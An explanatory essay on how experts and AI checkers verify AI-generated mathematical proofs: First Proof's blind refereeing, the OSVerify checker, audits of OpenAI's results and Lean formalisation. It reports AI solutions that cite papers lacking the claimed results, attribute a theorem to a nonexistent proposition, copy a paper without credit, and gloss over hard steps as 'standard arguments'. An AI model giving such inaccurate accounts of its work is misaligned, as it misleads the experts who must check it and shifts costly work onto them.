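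For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues collected ten problems whose authors had a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. They gave four AI systems 24 hours to solve all ten. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own, and the other three were harnesses, programs that call AI models many times and have them check the work. A technical failure left one harness without an answer to one problem, so there were 39 solutions to grade.

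The people who wrote the problems suggested referees who specialized in the same area, and 30 of these referees met at Harvard for two days. Two or three referees graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. They could ask one another to clarify mathematical points but had to reach their own verdicts, which the editors then combined into a single grade.

| Grade | Meaning | Solutions |
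|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any objections concern style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few faults that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | No clear way to save the approach | 19 |

The editors told referees that an error called for minor rather than major revisions if they would trust a mathematician in the field to correct it without anyone reviewing the correction. A correct, comprehensible proof could not be rated worse than minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. By this standard, 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

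The editors' summaries describe few disagreements between referees, mostly about how serious a fault was. For example, one referee called a proof in computability theory essentially flawless and another asked for minor revisions. But two or three referees from the same specialism may share a blind spot. The referees' reports also compare the AI solutions with the human ones, so the referees evidently knew how a correct proof could go. Readers of a new result don't have that help.

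Unlike the medical peer-review trials, which used planted errors, the test can't show how many errors the referees missed. Abouzaid and colleagues also published their results two days after grading ended, too soon to include errors found later.

### Faults that take a specialist to see

All three referees rejected an incorrect proof about random processes, and the editors remark that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error. The task was to settle whether a certain process can have more than one stable long-run distribution. The proof used a published result as if it held everywhere. The result holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions of probability zero, and the main difficulty of the problem lay in that difference.

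Another solution cited papers for a key lemma, but the papers did not contain it. The referees knew that even a slightly weaker version of the lemma was a form of Csóka's conjecture, which nobody had proved, so the fault was far more serious than a wrong citation.

Some faults took less knowledge to find. One solution quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of a real paper, but the paper contains no such statement. Anyone who could follow the theorem's wording could have found this error by checking the paper.

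Referees repeatedly found that solutions explained routine steps in great detail but covered the hardest ones only briefly, sometimes with a remark that a claim followed from "standard arguments". A non-expert who judged these proofs by their thoroughness would be badly misled, because only someone who knows the subject can tell which steps are hard.

The specialists reached their own limits on a problem about matroids, structures that generalise the idea of independent vectors. One solution claimed that a crucial result was already in the literature. The specialists established that it wasn't, since one citation covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. They could therefore tell that the argument was incomplete, but they couldn't tell whether the result was true. They suspected that it was, spent a lot of time on how to prove it, and concluded that a proof would take substantial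 work.

Knowledge also varies among people who work on the same subject. The people who wrote the computability problem took several days to solve it. A referee pointed out that an expert who knew the work of Turetsky and a few others well enough could have solved it in a few hours.

This checking was slow. Thirty referees wrote at least 78 reports at a two-day meeting, which allows at most about three-quarters of a working day per report. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that some correct solutions were so strange or clumsy that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. One solution about operator algebras had the right approach, but a referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to fix it.

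By October the AI systems had improved considerably. First Proof (2026) announced that the best harness solved nine of the ten new problems in the third batch, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Wrong solutions could now score below zero, while blanks scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this makes the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation. Siege, an Anthropic system, left five problems blank and solved three of the other five, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

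When fewer proofs are wrong, referees waste less time reading, but they may miss a larger share of the remaining errors, as people did with the Moses illusion.

### Suspecting an error and confirming it

AI now produces mathematics much faster than referees can read it. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, about half of them unverified. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. At First Proof's pace, two reports on each manuscript would take roughly 1,100 working days of specialists' time. First Proof limited its solutions to 12 pages, so longer manuscripts could take more time.

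Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built an AI checker called OSVerify to reduce the number of wrong proofs that reach experts. Like AI critiques, it relies on the idea that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one:

1. An AI model splits the proof into two parts, and may split each part again.
2. Acting as the proposer, the model examines the whole proof and then each part, and lists anything that might invalidate the argument. It has the full problem and proof available throughout.
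3. A validator, which can be the same model, receives one suspected error at a time and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial. It repeats this 16 times for each suspected error.
4. The program rejects the proof if the share of "substantial" verdicts on any one suspected error reaches a set threshold.

The proposer can afford to raise many false alarms because the validator should dismiss most of them.

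Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on solutions to First Proof problems, 59 of them wrong and 35 correct. They used fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability. With one of these models, and with false rejections limited to 5 percent, OSVerify rejected 58 percent of the wrong solutions, compared with 36 percent when the same model judged each whole solution 16 times and voted. With extra training for the validator, OSVerify rejected 62 percent of the wrong solutions and still accepted the other 38 percent. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used for the test, and because a 5 percent limit allows only one false rejection among 35 correct solutions.

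They also give a formula for the work left to experts. Let p be the share of candidate proofs that are correct, f the false acceptance rate and r the share of correct proofs that the checker wrongly rejects. For each correct proof that gets through, the number of proofs experts have to read is

1 + (1 − p)f / (p(1 − r))

If one candidate in ten is correct, experts without a checker read 10 proofs for each correct one. With the rates above, they would read 7.1 with the voting method and 5.0 with the untrained version of OSVerify. They still have to judge every proof that passes, and they never see the correct ones that the checker rejects.

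### Mistakes that authors and reviewers missed

Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, reports that it found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that claimed progress on a central problem. For this work, OSVerify used GPT-6 Astra instead of a weak model. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after revision.

The eleven cases are good evidence that experts can recognise an error once somebody points to it, but they don't show that experts had read the preprints closely and missed the errors. Nie and colleagues specify that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked the mistakes, and they say only that human experts might have needed substantial effort to find them.

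People who checked an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years, missed a mistake in it. Twelve rounds of AI review also missed it. OSVerify found the mistake and suggested repairs for the three places it affected. However, Liu is an author of both the proof and the checker, and a single success chosen by the checker's developers is weak evidence of how often experts miss such errors.

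In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers over several months. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and all five turned out to be real. One was in a paper that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written in 2023 and had wondered about for some time. That mistake had gone unnoticed through both the authors' own checks and publication in a journal. The count excludes any mistakes the AI may have missed in the other papers.

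Tim Gehrunger reports in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that many mathematicians now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them. Gehrunger, who leads the team behind First Proof's best-scoring harness, compares the results of a search for counterexamples in papers posted online before and after the start of August 2026. The share with a major error, meaning that a central claim needed reworking, fell from 5.95 percent of 656 papers to 1.46 percent of 137, which is only two papers. The share with no counterexample rose from 36 to 61 percent, as one would expect if authors were catching more mistakes before posting, though the two sets of papers may differ in other ways.

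### A human audit, and an error that wasn't there

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. No confirmed serious error remained in any main result. But the assessments varied a lot in depth, and three of the ten results had only one assessment each. A reviewer of another result recalculated an important constant without rederiving all the estimates around it.

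Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between finding no error and having checked the whole proof. They consider the proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture, a statement about convex shapes, incompletely verified. Neither of the proof's two reviewers confirmed an error. One recommended minor revisions, while the other wanted major ones because several steps were too compressed to check fully.

An early review of a result in quantum information reported a convincing but nonexistent mistake because software had extracted a formula incorrectly from a PDF. The formula contained the probability that an event fails, written with a bar over the event's symbol. The software dropped the bar, which turned it into the probability that the event succeeds. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula and could even have supported a counterexample to it. The revised audit withdrew the objection after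 an inspection of the typeset page.

Sienicki and Sienicki had contributed to that audit and used AI to help write the later one, so their account is candid but not independent. It is also consistent with the mistakes in the eleven preprints, which belong to the later October release. The main conclusions still held after those mistakes were fixed, so they might not have counted as serious errors in a main result.

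Later research sometimes provides better evidence than another review. One of OpenAI's August results was that a problem about finding the nearest point in a grid is hard to solve even approximately. Another researcher has since proved a stronger version. If both proofs use the same definitions and assumptions, a correct proof of the stronger version also establishes OpenAI's result, even if OpenAI's argument contains an unnoticed mistake.

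### What a computer-checked proof settles

Proof assistants such as Lean remove the need for a reader to check the steps of a proof. A person, or now often an AI model, writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks the proof. If it passes, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms, even if few people understand the subject.

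A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. For example, a careless author formalising Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, might define a prime as any positive whole number that is divisible by 1 and by itself. Every positive whole number fits that definition, so 10 = 4 + 6 would count as a sum of two primes. The kernel would correctly accept a very short proof, but the theorem would not be about actual primes. Anyone who remembers what a prime is can see this mistake, but checking the definitions in a specialised field may take a domain expert.

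*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent of OpenAI's 372 October results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Liu describes a dispute over OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow with an external force. The Lean proof is about 230,000 lines long, and critics questioned whether its formal statement matches the informal one.

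Some results take much less effort to check. In July 2026 Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, roughly the claim that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be reversed. The disproof is an explicit map that sends different points to the same point, and other researchers verified it with a proof assistant within a day. But Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results. Most of the others are general proofs, which nobody can confirm by working out one example.

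Formal checking can verify every line of a proof without revealing where its ideas came from or whether it credits them. Three of First Proof's June solutions to a problem about Möbius bands closely followed a 2025 paper by Richard Schwartz, who had also set the problem. Two of them didn't cite the paper, although both reused even its labels. The referees recognised the source immediately, and one complained that it was "pretty shocking" that their own paper wasn't cited.

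### Correct without being understood

People can also accept a formal proof without understanding why the theorem is true. Mathematicians have argued about this since 1976, when Appel and Haken used a computer to check the cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, and some doubted that a proof no person can survey is a proof. In November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. Liu reports that the proof came as about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note, with no conventional paper. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

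Besides checking correctness, experts judge whether an idea is new and whether it will help with other problems, which requires understanding the idea. First Proof's referees found the ideas hard to understand even in short proofs. One described a correct June solution as following the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". In October, referees scored exposition separately, and a third of the best harness's solutions received negative average scores for it.

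In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and nine mathematicians then verified the argument and wrote an explanation of it. Nie and colleagues cite Henry Cohn's warning, in a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, that people who produce AI-generated solutions without verifying them can shift a lot of work onto other researchers.

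### Too few experts, or none

One reading of this evidence is that qualified experts can judge this work reliably but are scarce. First Proof's referees gave specific reasons for their verdicts, which others in the field can check, and experts recognised real errors when an AI checker pointed them out. If that is generally true, developers mainly need more of these experts' time, and automatic checkers can save some of it by removing the worst candidates.

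However, First Proof's design favours this reading. Every problem had a short human proof, and its authors could suggest colleagues able to judge a new proof. When AI solves a problem that no person has solved, experts have no human proof to compare with the AI's, and there may be nobody who knows all the mathematics it uses.

Mathematics is also easier to judge than most technical subjects. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that formal deduction alone usually can't settle whether a result in physics, chemistry or biology is valid, because that also depends on modelling assumptions and data. Experts also seem less reliable in these sciences, given that GPQA's specialists made mistakes and Sachdeva and colleagues' physicists disagreed with each other.

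Some evidence supports the other reading, that no single person is an expert on everything in some AI-written texts. The team that set First Proof's random-process problem said its own solution had required both people who had the idea for the main proof and people who knew how to prove the estimates it needed. The people who wrote a probability problem said their main idea was a connection to a conjecture about sets of numbers, which takes wide knowledge to spot. A proof that combines distant fields may have no domain expert, only several near-experts who each lack different knowledge.

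When a text spans several fields, evaluators with different strengths are more useful than several with the same training. Suppose a proof has two halves from different fields and contains one error, which is equally likely to be in either half. Each referee has an 80 percent chance of catching an error in their own field and a 20 percent chance in the other, and whether one referee catches it doesn't affect the other's chances. Two referees from the same field will catch the error 96 percent of the time if it is in their half and 36 percent of the time if it isn't, or 66 percent overall. One referee from each field will catch it 84 percent of the time, whichever half it is in.

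Even two well-chosen referees, each checking half of a proof, can miss an error in how the halves fit together. If their fields use the same term in slightly different senses, each may correctly approve their own half even though the whole proof fails. A reviewer of one of OpenAI's August proofs, about infinite groups, stressed that the conventions in results taken from other papers have to match those in the proof.
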